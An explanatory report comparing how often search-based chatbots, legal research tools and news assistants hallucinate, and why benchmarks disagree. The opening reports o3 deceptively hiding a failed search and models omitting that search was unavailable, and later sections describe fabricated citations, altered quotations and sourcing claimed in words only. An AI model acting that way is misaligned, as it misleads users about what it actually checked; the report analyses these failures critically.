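A chatbot's search tool can fail. When OpenAI disabled the browsing tool or made it return errors, it classified 61% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 11% of GPT-5 Thinking's. Earlier models tended to make up information in this situation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly measures how often a model fails to mention that search was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous leading model, failed to mention it ten times as often as Astra. A user who assumes that the chatbot has looked something up may have no way to notice that the search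 failed.

### Harder prompts and relative improvements

OpenAI's 2026 documents use prompts on which models are especially likely to fail. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to ChatGPT, covers conversations that depend heavily on facts, conversations in which users had flagged an error, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol had factual error rates roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced, on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna had rates over 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant on the medical, legal and financial questions and about 30% lower on the other two sets.

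In its announcement of the update, OpenAI reported that responses with at least one factual error were 68% less common with Sol and 62% less common with Luna on financial, medical and legal prompts. It credited Sol's better use of the sources it finds, an area where GPT-5.2 did badly on HalluHard. But these are relative reductions, so we can't tell from them how many errors remain. A 60% reduction could take a rate from 50% to 20% or from 5% to 2%. OpenAI also warns that rates on these prompts do not reflect ordinary use.

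The hallucination section of the GPT-6 Astra card uses only conversations that users had flagged. It measures whether a model makes any error and whether it repeats the error the user reported. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both. This could exaggerate progress, because the conversations are in the set only because an earlier model got something wrong. A new model that is no more accurate overall would still avoid some of those mistakes and make others in conversations outside the set. How much this favors Astra over Sol depends on how many of the flagged answers came from Sol, but the card attributes them only to "prior models".

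The launch post lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2%. The benchmark probably measures how often a model claims abilities it lacks, not how often it states false facts. OpenAI lists it under alignment, and the text above it describes Astra as three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities, which matches the ratio of the two scores.

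The figure was also unstable. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post and found that Astra's score went from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day. An OpenAI spokesperson told her that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version and test run. That variation is large relative to a score of 4.2%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained that the system card has "barely any details" about the benchmark and omits even the number of test items.

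### How rates of 1% and 38% can both be right

The gap is widest for GPT-5.2 Thinking. According to the website Aigazine, OpenAI's system card for that model reported errors in 0.8% of claims and a major error in 5.8% of responses. On HalluHard, the model's error rate averaged 38.2% with search and 53.8% without.

This is partly because the questions differ. Most questions people ask a chatbot have well-documented answers, while Fan and colleagues chose fields full of details that few web pages contain, and then asked follow-up questions. The grading standards also differ. OpenAI's graders check factuality, whereas HalluHard's judge checks whether the cited source supports the claim.

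The error rate also depends on which claims are checked. Suppose a chatbot writes several answers about school segregation that contain 100 claims, 20 of them with citations. HalluHard's judge checks only those 20 and finds six that their sources do not support, a rate of 30%. Four of the six are still true. One, for example, correctly dates *Brown* to 1954 but cites a history that never gives the year. A fact-checker looking for false claims among all 100 finds the other two and one more among the 80 without citations, a rate of 3%.

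Neither OpenAI nor Fan and colleagues scored the same responses by both standards, so it is unclear how much of the real gap comes from harder questions and how much from the stricter standard. On HalluHard's coding questions, which do not depend on citations, 15.8% of GPT-5.2's responses with search contained a hallucination. That is much closer to OpenAI's figure of 5.8% of responses than to the model's 52.6% of claims on research questions. Coding is a different kind of task, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the demand for accurate citations accounts for a good part of the gap.

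Even OpenAI's own figures are not all comparable. In August 2025 it reported errors in 4.5% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims and major errors in 4.8% of its responses. In the later comparison that Aigazine describes, the rates for the same model are 1.1% and 7.3% respectively. The rates moved in opposite directions, which suggests that OpenAI changed the prompts, the grader or the way it counts claims. GPT-5.2's 0.8% can therefore be compared with the later 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking, but not with the original 4.5%.

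## Legal research tools sold as free of hallucination

Legal research tools retrieve from databases of genuine court decisions and statutes that professional editors maintain, so their mistakes are much less likely than a web-searching model's to come from a bad source. Magesh and colleagues tested three of these tools in 2024 and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of responses. Because the documents were genuine, the errors came mostly from choosing the wrong document or misreading the right one.

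### What the companies promised

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate legal research in the United States. In late 2023 both began selling chatbots connected to their databases. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its chatbot, Lexis+ AI. Thomson Reuters wrote that it avoided hallucinations by relying on "the trusted content within Westlaw". Magesh and colleagues noted that neither company had published evidence for these claims.

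The word "linked" limits LexisNexis's promise. Jeffrey Pfeifer, the company's chief product officer, explained in LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) that a link lets the user open the source, and that the company could not validate any citation without one. So the promise covers reference failures but not content failures. Magesh and colleagues objected that a tool could meet this promise by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer.

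Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, said in a podcast that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". In the full quotation, which LawSites printed, he added that made-up case names and statutes had become rare. His claim is also about reference failures, though a lawyer could easily take it to mean that the answers were nearly always right.

### How the researchers tested the tools

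Magesh and colleagues assembled 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, including some from practice bar exams, and 70 had answers that depended on the court or the date. Another 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers registered the questions publicly before running the study, so they could not keep only the ones the tools got wrong.

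They graded every response by hand. Their examples use the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, which the Supreme Court recognized in *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015):

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Correct, with citations that support it | "Yes", citing *Obergefell* |
| Incomplete | A refusal, or a correct answer without citations | "Yes", citing nothing |
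| Hallucinated | False, or cites a source that does not support it | "No", or "Yes" citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning |

This standard is stricter than faithfulness because the cited source must also be valid law for the court hearing the case. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues for a similar standard, since whether a case supports a claim depends on the jurisdiction and date as well as the words of the opinion.

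A fourth person, who had not seen the first three graders' decisions, regraded 48 of the responses and agreed with 85% of the grades. That much disagreement could shift a tool's rate by several percentage points, but it is unlikely to explain a difference as large as that between 17% and 33%.

### Error rates with and without retrieval

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
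| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 20% | 62% | about 18% |

GPT-4, without retrieval, hallucinated on 43% of the same questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Lexis+ AI's rate was 60% lower than that, and Westlaw's was 23% lower. The comparison may somewhat overstate the legal tools' advantage, because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which discourages it from declining to answer.

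A tool can also lower its hallucination rate by answering fewer questions. Excluding incomplete responses, hallucinations appeared in 21% of responses from Lexis+ AI, 44% from Westlaw and nearly half from Ask Practical Law AI. Magesh and colleagues found that when the two Thomson Reuters products answered, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Only Lexis+ AI gave clearly better answers than GPT-4.

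Westlaw's tool also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219, which gave it more chances to make a mistake. If Lexis+ AI's answers had been as long, with the same rate of independent errors per word, about 26% of them would have contained a hallucination. Length could therefore explain roughly half of the gap between the two tools' hallucination rates.

### The dispute over the products and the questions

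The first version of the study, released in May 2024, did not include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access, so the only one of its products the researchers tested was Ask Practical Law AI, which retrieves from the company's guides, checklists and templates rather than from cases and statutes. Emily Colbert, who runs that product, objected in Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial* that the company had not built it for researching cases and statutes, and had designed it to decline questions outside its content. This is a fair explanation for many of the product's incomplete responses.

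Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker made the same objection with an example. Ask Practical Law AI had accepted the premise of a question about why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, although she had joined the majority. Lambert put the question to Westlaw's tool, which corrected the mistake. But he also said in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) that the vendors had over-promised on retrieval.

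Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to AI-Assisted Research, the product it had recommended, and Colbert wrote that she was confident of positive results. The tool answered more than twice as many questions accurately as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated nearly twice as often.

Dahn replied for Thomson Reuters that the tool was about 90% accurate in internal tests on hundreds of real research questions, with two lawyers grading each answer. He suggested that the study used types of questions that customers rarely or never ask. Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that they made the questions difficult and that their results do not estimate hallucination rates in ordinary use. But the rates were also high on the general research questions, so unusual questions cannot fully explain the results. Dahn's post doesn't include the test questions or the graded answers, so outsiders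 cannot check the 90% figure.

Pfeifer likewise told LawSites that LexisNexis's own analysis showed a much lower rate, and that the researchers had defined hallucination more broadly than the company did. He added that LexisNexis had released a new version of Lexis+ AI in late April 2024, after the tests. The 17% rate may well not apply to that version, but he did not publish another figure.

In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024), Dahn later recommended replacing "hallucination" with "errors" or "inaccuracies" because people often use "hallucination" only for fabrications. The change would make the advertising clearer, but it would not help a lawyer who relies on a misread case.

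### Real cases cited for the wrong law

Many of the errors concerned a case's holding, its ruling on the legal question. *Robers v. United States* (2014) was about how much a man who had obtained mortgages by fraud owed the banks. The law let him subtract any part of the lost property the banks had got back. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers* for the claim that taking the collateral, here the houses, counts as getting back part of the loan. The Supreme Court had held the opposite, because the banks had lost money and houses did not count as a return of it.

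Lexis+ AI made a subtler mistake about police searches. It said that officers may search a car for identification if the driver cannot produce any. It attributed this rule to the California case *Arturo D.* and cited *People v. Lopez* in support. *Lopez* is a real case that discusses the rule, but the California Supreme Court used it to overrule *Arturo D.* A lawyer who checked only that the link worked would miss the error.

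Even an error like this is hard to trace to a single step. If the software gave the model only the part of *Lopez* that describes the old rule, the model may have summarized its input faithfully. If the input included the new ruling, the model misread or ignored it. The tools list the documents they retrieve but don't show which passages the model receives, so Magesh and colleagues could only infer likely causes. They often assigned more than one to the same response:

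| Likely cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not find the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Used an authority that does not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Misread a source or reasoned badly | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreed with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

By this count, errors in choosing sources were more common with Lexis+ AI, and errors in interpreting them were more common with Westlaw. For example, a court had described a company's announcement that it would recognize its users' intellectual property, and Westlaw's answer presented this as the court's own ruling.

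Choosing sources is difficult because similar words can have different legal meanings. When the researchers asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. They also asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. To find relevant sources, Ask Practical Law AI had to identify negligence as the legal issue, but it retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

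The tools rarely accepted false premises, and they answered questions containing them more accurately than any other kind. In one exception, Lexis+ AI was asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, and offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real but not notable case by a different judge. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the search matched the plaintiff's name, Luther, and the word "judge", which appears nine times in the short order.

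A database of genuine documents also contains law that is no longer valid. Westlaw puts a red flag on cases that later courts have overruled or reversed. The researchers repeatedly found claims that came from such cases but had no citation. They suspect that the software removed citations to flagged cases but left the claims in place, which would have hidden the sources that readers most needed to check.

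### Separating retrieval errors from reading errors

Kim and Lee built the systems they tested in *Where Does Legal AI Fail?* (2025), so they could inspect every step. At KAIST, a research university in South Korea, they collected 1,039 questions that citizens had sent to the finance ministry, along with the officials' answers. Their systems searched 41,389 passages of Korean law and fetched 200 for each question. A second program, called a reranker, sorted these by relevance, and the top 20 went to a language model. The 12 systems combined three search methods, two rerankers and two language models, GPT-4o and the Korean model EXAONE-3.5.

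GPT-4o then compared each answer with the official's answer. An answer counted as correct if its conclusion and reasoning both matched, and incorrect if neither did. GPT-4o made each comparison twice, once with the answers in each order, and an answer counted as inconclusive if the two verdicts differed.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no retrieval | 10.4% | 48.5% | 41.1% |
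| GPT-4o, with retrieval | 12.5–13.8% | 41.2–43.4% | 43.2–46.3% |
| EXAONE-3.5, no retrieval | 9.5% | 58.6% | 31.9% |
| EXAONE-3.5, with retrieval | 11.3–14.4% | 24.2–28.0% | 60.0–61.5% |

Retrieval more than halved EXAONE's incorrect answers, but most of that drop was matched by a rise in inconclusive answers. The share of correct answers rose by only a few percentage points for both models.

Kim and Lee also had GPT-4o label the cause of each error. It labeled about 72% of its own errors as misinterpreting the law and 27% as retrieving the wrong law. Misinterpretation was also the most common label for most of the EXAONE systems, but for two of them about 60% of errors were labeled retrieval failures. Kim and Lee conclude that better retrieval alone would not fix most of GPT-4o's errors.

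The 72% probably understates the role of retrieval. For more than half of the questions, the search found none of the laws the official had cited, even among 200 passages. The judge was given only the question and the two answers, not the retrieved passages. If the search missed a law and GPT-4o named it from parametric memory but got the details wrong, the judge could label the error a misinterpretation, even though retrieving the text might have prevented it.

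Incorrect answers were also significantly less common in all six GPT-4o systems when the relevant laws ranked higher among the passages. Kim and Lee further argue that finding more of the relevant laws among the 200 passages can worsen answers by overloading the model. This is less convincing, because the model always received 20 passages, however many relevant ones the search had found, and correct answers became significantly rarer in only two of the 12 systems.

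### Tests of newer tools

The products have changed since 2024. In the largest later comparison, *VLAIR* (2025), the AI evaluation company Vals AI tested three newer legal tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, against ChatGPT with web search. Law firms supplied 200 research questions with reference answers, and lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing which product had written them. The legal tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. These averages include partial credit, so the remaining 20% or so is not a hallucination rate.

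The specialized databases helped more with sources: the legal tools scored six points higher than ChatGPT on average for citing relevant and valid authorities. All four products scored between 74% and 78% overall, compared with 69% for lawyers who worked without generative AI. So a tool can make a fair number of mistakes and still do better than the lawyer who would otherwise have answered. But the lawyers' answers were shorter, and Vals AI notes that they may have lost points for leaving out parts of the expected answer.

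The Vals AI results include neither Lexis+ AI nor Westlaw. Vals AI lets companies withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results made public. Companies have more reason to withdraw after a bad result, so the published scores may overstate how well the market as a whole performs. The 2024 figures for the two market leaders are still used because there is no newer independent test. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), for example, cites the rate of about one in six.

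A smaller trial suggests that limiting the documents a tool searches does not solve the problem. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), experienced defenders put 100 questions to NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering from documents that the user supplies. It searched only a small set of relevant briefs, yet 66% of its answers had problems. These included invented citations and wrong references to the briefs, but also failures to deal with legal nuances, so the 66% covers more than hallucinations.

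Errors that nobody catches before filing end up in court. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The increase may reflect wider use and closer scrutiny rather than worse tools. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) attributes most reported incidents to consumer chatbots, but in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

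Thomson Reuters has always told customers to check the tool's answers, and Dahn argued that they can usually spot a wrong one quickly with its references and Westlaw's other features. Magesh and colleagues were less optimistic, because checking every proposition by hand takes up much of the time the tool is supposed to save. To catch an error like the one about *Lopez*, the lawyer has to read the case.

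## AI assistants answering questions about the news

No model has this morning's news in its weights, so an assistant that answers questions about current events depends heavily on search. It searches the open web rather than an edited legal database, and many news publishers block it. In one 2025 study, journalists found that assistants answered more than 60% of requests to identify a news article incorrectly. In another, journalists found a serious problem in 45% of assistants' answers to questions about the news. In 2026, academic researchers found that the best models correctly answered over 90% of multiple-choice questions about same-day news. Models improved between these studies, but the journalists and academics also counted very different things as errors.

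In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 10% of respondents used chatbots for news, up three percentage points from a year earlier, according to Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026).

### Finding the article behind a quotation

In February 2025, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight search tools for *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review. They took an excerpt from each of ten articles from each of 20 publishers and asked every tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in total. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results. They then checked by hand whether each tool had the right article, publisher and address.

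Perplexity answered 37% of its queries incorrectly, ChatGPT 67% and Grok 3 94%. Few of the wrong answers came with a warning. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 responses, so at least 119 of its errors (89%) came without a warning. It never declined to answer. The paid tools Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 answered more queries correctly than their free equivalents but also more incorrectly, mainly because they declined less often.

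Unlike the other assistants, Copilot declined more queries than it answered. According to TechSpot, it gave 96 answers, of which 16 were completely correct, 14 partially correct and 66 completely incorrect. It was therefore completely wrong on 33% of all queries, but on 69% of those it answered.

Many of these errors were in the citations. Grok 3 cited a link that led to an error page in 154 of its 200 responses, often even when it had identified the article correctly. DeepSeek credited an excerpt to the wrong source 115 times out of 200.

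The task favors an ordinary search engine, which can match the exact words of an excerpt, and few people use a chatbot this way. Some of the publishers had also blocked the tools' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, so a tool may have been unable to open the article, though it could still have declined to answer. The test is therefore better evidence of what these tools did when a search failed than of how often they misinformed people about the news.

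### How journalists graded 2,709 answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a much larger study with the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries generated more than 3,000 answers with the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, which they then evaluated. The main results come from 2,709 answers to 30 shared questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?"

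The graders were 271 journalists, who did not know which assistant had written an answer. They rated its accuracy, its sourcing, whether it separated opinion from fact, whether it added opinions of its own to a broadcaster's reporting, and whether it gave enough context. They called a problem "significant" if it had a material effect, such as an error that could mislead the reader. The table gives the percentage of answers with a significant problem:

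| Assistant | Any kind | Sourcing | Facts | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76 | 72 | 14 | 13 |
| Copilot | 37 | 15 | 18 | 23 |
| ChatGPT | 36 | 24 | 20 | 10 |
| Perplexity | 30 | 15 | 16 | 10 |
| **All** | **45** | **31** | **17** | **14** |

The "Facts" column leaves out misquotations. When the EBU included them, 20% of all answers had a significant accuracy problem, with rates for the four assistants ranging from 18% to 22%.

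Gemini had by far the most answers with a significant problem but the fewest with seriously wrong facts. In 42% of its answers it gave no link to a specific page, which counted as a significant sourcing problem even if the answer was true. Its answers were often short, which left less room for factual mistakes. Without Gemini, the share of answers with any significant problem falls from 45% to about 34%, and the share with a sourcing problem from 31% to 18%.

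The headline of the EBU press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) gives the rate of misrepresentation as 45%. That overstates the finding, because the 45% includes accurate answers with no link or too little context. Among answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's content, 15% gave a seriously inaccurate version of it. This is closer to what most readers would understand by misrepresentation.

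### Wrong popes and altered quotations

Pope Francis died on April 21, 2025, and Leo XIV succeeded him. In late May, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told a broadcaster that Francis was the current pope. Copilot cited the Dutch Wikipedia page on Francis and gave the date of his death in the next sentence. The search had probably supplied the date, but the model still produced the old answer. ChatGPT was answering a question from the Finnish broadcaster Yle, and it cited a Wikipedia page about Yle that does not mention the pope's position.

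Other errors came from old pages. When asked about bird flu, Copilot answered that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. The answer may have matched the article, but it was almost 20 years out of date.

Assistants also altered quotations. In an answer about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, Perplexity quoted the union leader Sharon Graham as saying "drastic pay reductions", but the BBC article it cited quotes her as saying "savage pay cuts". A fact-checker might accept the new wording as a paraphrase, but Graham did not say those words. The same answer contained two quotations that the BBC could not find anywhere. Of the 1,053 answers in the study that included a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with one.

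The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, and search may be part of the reason. The EBU cites NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, which reported that chatbots gave no answer to 31% of its questions in August 2024 but answered all of them a year later. NewsGuard linked the change to live web search and saw it as a cause of an increase in false answers. A model without search might have replied that it had no recent information, whereas a model with search can usually find some page to answer from, even if that page is wrong.

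### Were the graders or the questions unfair?

The broadcasters have a stake in the results. They compete with assistants for readers, want more control over how AI companies use their content, and are pressing regulators to act. CBC/Radio-Canada, which took part, is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Hiding the assistants' names kept the journalists from favoring one product, but it could not keep them from grading all four too harshly. Each broadcaster's project team rechecked every significant problem for clear evidence, which should have removed some unfair grades. Any remaining bias would probably affect judgments about context and tone more than judgments about clear factual errors, such as naming the wrong pope.

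The questions were not especially difficult. The EBU took them from real audience searches and chose the ones most broadcasters had covered. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. The test was easier than ordinary use in two respects. The organizers had to set the questions well in advance, so fewer concerned developing stories. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies also lifted their blocks while they collected the answers.

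However, the wording of the prompts may have made Gemini look worse. Every question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. In 54% of its answers, Gemini made wrong or unverifiable sourcing claims, most often by naming a broadcaster without linking to it. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers. One Gemini answer, for example, attributed several claims about the Los Angeles fires to CBC News, but none of its five links led there. The EBU suspects that Gemini was complying with the request in words only. If so, its 72% rate of sourcing problems may not apply to people who ask about the news without naming a source.

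### Changes between 2024 and 2026

The BBC had tested the same four assistants in December 2024. According to The Decoder, one of Gemini's answers in that round included the false claim that Britain's National Health Service advises against vaping. The NHS recommends e-cigarettes to help people quit smoking. In the BBC's tests, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% of 362 in 2024 to 37% of 237 in 2025, and the share with serious accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. The drop in serious accuracy problems could be due to chance, but the overall drop is unlikely to be.

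Gemini's accuracy improved most, with serious problems falling from 46% of its answers to 25%, while ChatGPT's and Perplexity's did not improve. The comparison is rough. The BBC mostly used paid versions of the assistants in the first round and free ones in the second, which may hide some progress. But the second round also had fewer questions about fast-moving stories.

In October 2025 the EBU was looking for ways to repeat the study regularly, but it does not appear to have published a new round by early December 2026. The models it tested are now old. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o during the test, and OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in the free version before the EBU published its results.

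The best evidence on newer models comes from *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models with web search on 2,100 questions over 14 days in February 2026. Each day, a language model wrote multiple-choice questions about details in that day's articles from BBC services in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. The older and smaller GPT-4o mini got 69.0%.

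Suzgun and colleagues also tested the models with search turned off, which the journalists did not do. Accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. Guessing among five options would give 20%, so the models could work out some answers from older knowledge, but search removed most of the errors.

Suzgun and colleagues asked models one day's questions both with five answer options and without any, as real users would ask them. Accuracy averaged 87% with options and about 71% without. The test also measured agreement with a particular article. BBC Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language sources gave 10–12%. A model that answered from the English sources was marked wrong, although it had copied its source faithfully and may have used a different but reasonable measure. Models did worst in Hindi, partly because they often relied on English pages. They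 answered 79% of the Hindi questions correctly, compared with 89% to 91% for the other five services.

In 39% of the errors, the search had found nothing adequate, and in another 33% it had found a related source with different details. Only 3% came from misreading the right source. These labels are approximate, since the three language models that assigned them agreed unanimously on only about half of the errors. Even so, the pattern differs sharply from that of Westlaw's legal tool, where most errors involved misreading or bad reasoning. The news questions asked for a single number, name or place, which is easy to copy from the right page, while a court's holding takes more interpretation.

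Models that answered well-formed questions accurately also did much worse when the user's question contained a mistake. When Suzgun and colleagues changed a detail to give the question a false premise, models that had scored 88% to 96% fell to between 19% and 70%. The most vulnerable model accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

Another 2026 study, *Introducing NewsBench* by the evaluation company Forum AI, used a much broader standard. It describes 12,542 answers from four popular chatbots and puts the chance of a flawed answer about the US midterm elections at 90%. That figure covers factual errors, partisan bias and citations of foreign state-controlled media. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). That is still a high rate for newer models. Forum AI also found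 that the answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain buried factual errors, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

### The same question every day

The Tow Center gave each excerpt to each tool only once, and its researchers expected that a second attempt would often give a different result. Answers can vary because the model picks tokens at random and because a search can return different pages. If two answers conflict and the facts have not changed in between, at least one answer is wrong.

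Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. It tested five models, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*. The charity published its first results in October 2026 as *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff graded by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They assessed whether the answers were accurate, up to date, consistent and, on civic questions, balanced, and how open they were about sources and uncertainty.

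Many of the answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central false claims about the more sensitive topics. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, including policies and figures that had changed. Several gave a single answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differed between its four nations. Clear failures of consistency were rarer. There were only a handful, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

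Even occasional inconsistency matters to people who ask only once. If a chatbot is asked the same question every day and answers correctly 90% of the time, with each day's answer independent of the others, it has a 52% chance of being wrong at least once in a week. A person who asks on a day when it is wrong has no way to tell. If the search returns an outdated page, the chatbot may instead give the same wrong answer every day until the search finds a newer one.

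An earlier trial suggests that a correct page on the web may not be enough to stop chatbots from giving misinformation. The charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about faked content and false claims circulating online, both before and after it had written about them, and several models gave misinformation in both periods. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* counts dozens of major errors in that trial. The trial is poor evidence of an everyday error rate because its questions about false claims were harder than most news questions.

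### Compared with searching for oneself

The EBU did not measure how well people would have done without an assistant. It acknowledges that news organizations make similar errors, though they also have procedures for correcting them. The Tow Center had a baseline of sorts in Google, which could find every article because the researchers had used only excerpts that it could find.

A British experiment made a more useful comparison, between chatbots and ordinary search engines. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) describes how researchers measured people's political knowledge before and after they looked up issues. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that people who used chatbots learned about as much as those who used search engines. A missing link or a misattributed quotation may have little effect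 on what people learn, so an assistant could have many of the sourcing problems that the EBU found and still leave its users about as well informed as a search engine would. The altered words in Perplexity's answer would still be a serious error for a journalist who needs to quote someone.

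## What models do with incomplete, wrong or conflicting documents

When an assistant gets a news story wrong, it is often hard to tell whether the search found a bad page or the model misread a good one. Researchers can separate these causes by choosing the documents themselves. Several leading models still add unsupported information to about one in ten summaries of a text they are given. If the text is relevant but incomplete, models often guess when they should decline to answer. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) found that models given a false passage followed it over a correct answer from memory 31% to 63% of the time, depending on the model.

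### When the right document is present

The simplest test asks a model to summarize a document it has been given, without searching for anything. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, ranks models this way in its *Hallucination Leaderboard*, using a classifier called HHEM to check each summary against its document. The test measures whether a summary is faithful to the document, not whether its claims are true.

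In August 2025 the best models on Vectara's hallucination leaderboard had rates of 0.6% to 0.9%, which left little room to tell them apart. Vectara then made the test harder by expanding it from 1,000 articles to over 7,700, including longer and more complex ones, according to Awadallah and Mendelevitch in *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard*. The articles range from 50 to 24,000 words, according to DEV.co, and Vectara keeps them private. In the May 2026 results that CodingFleet lists, the rates were 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7.

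This doesn't mean that models got worse, because the articles are harder, Vectara has updated the classifier, and the two sets of figures cover different models. The rates are also per summary, so if each summary contained ten independent claims, 10.4% would correspond to about 1.1% per claim.

Measured error rates also depend on the choice of judge. Researchers from Vectara and several universities discuss the limits of HHEM in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) and propose an alternative called FaithJudge. FaithJudge is a language model that judges summaries with human-annotated examples in its input. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives hallucination rates of 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 15.9% for GPT-4o and 16.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All these figures are for models that already have the right text, so better search would not remove the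 errors.

### Copying from the text and writing from memory

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause of such errors inside models, mainly a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. Each layer of the model has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, including those of the retrieved document, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. Earlier research suggests that the feed-forward networks store much of what the model learned in training. Both the heads and the networks add their output to a running vector, which the model finally converts into probabilities for the next token.

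Sun and colleagues measured how much each part contributed. For an attention head, they took the 10% of document tokens it weighted most heavily and calculated how similar their vectors were to the newly generated token's vector. High similarity suggests that the model is using the document. For a feed-forward network, they converted the running vector into provisional next-token probabilities just before and just after the network. A large change in those probabilities suggests that the network has added something from parametric memory.

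They then compared responses that human annotators had labeled as hallucinated or truthful, where "truthful" meant consistent with an accurate document. Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had higher average scores for using the document in the truthful responses than in the hallucinated ones, where the feed-forward networks in later layers added more from memory. The attention heads most closely associated with hallucination tended to be "copying heads", which carry information from one token to another. These heads sometimes missed the relevant passage, but more often they found it and the model then lost the information.

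To test whether these parts affect the output, Sun and colleagues added noise to the copying heads' attention and amplified the later feed-forward networks while the model processed truthful responses. This changed the probability of the truthful text significantly more than doing the same to other heads and networks. That is better evidence than a correlation, but the scores are only rough measures of copying and memory.

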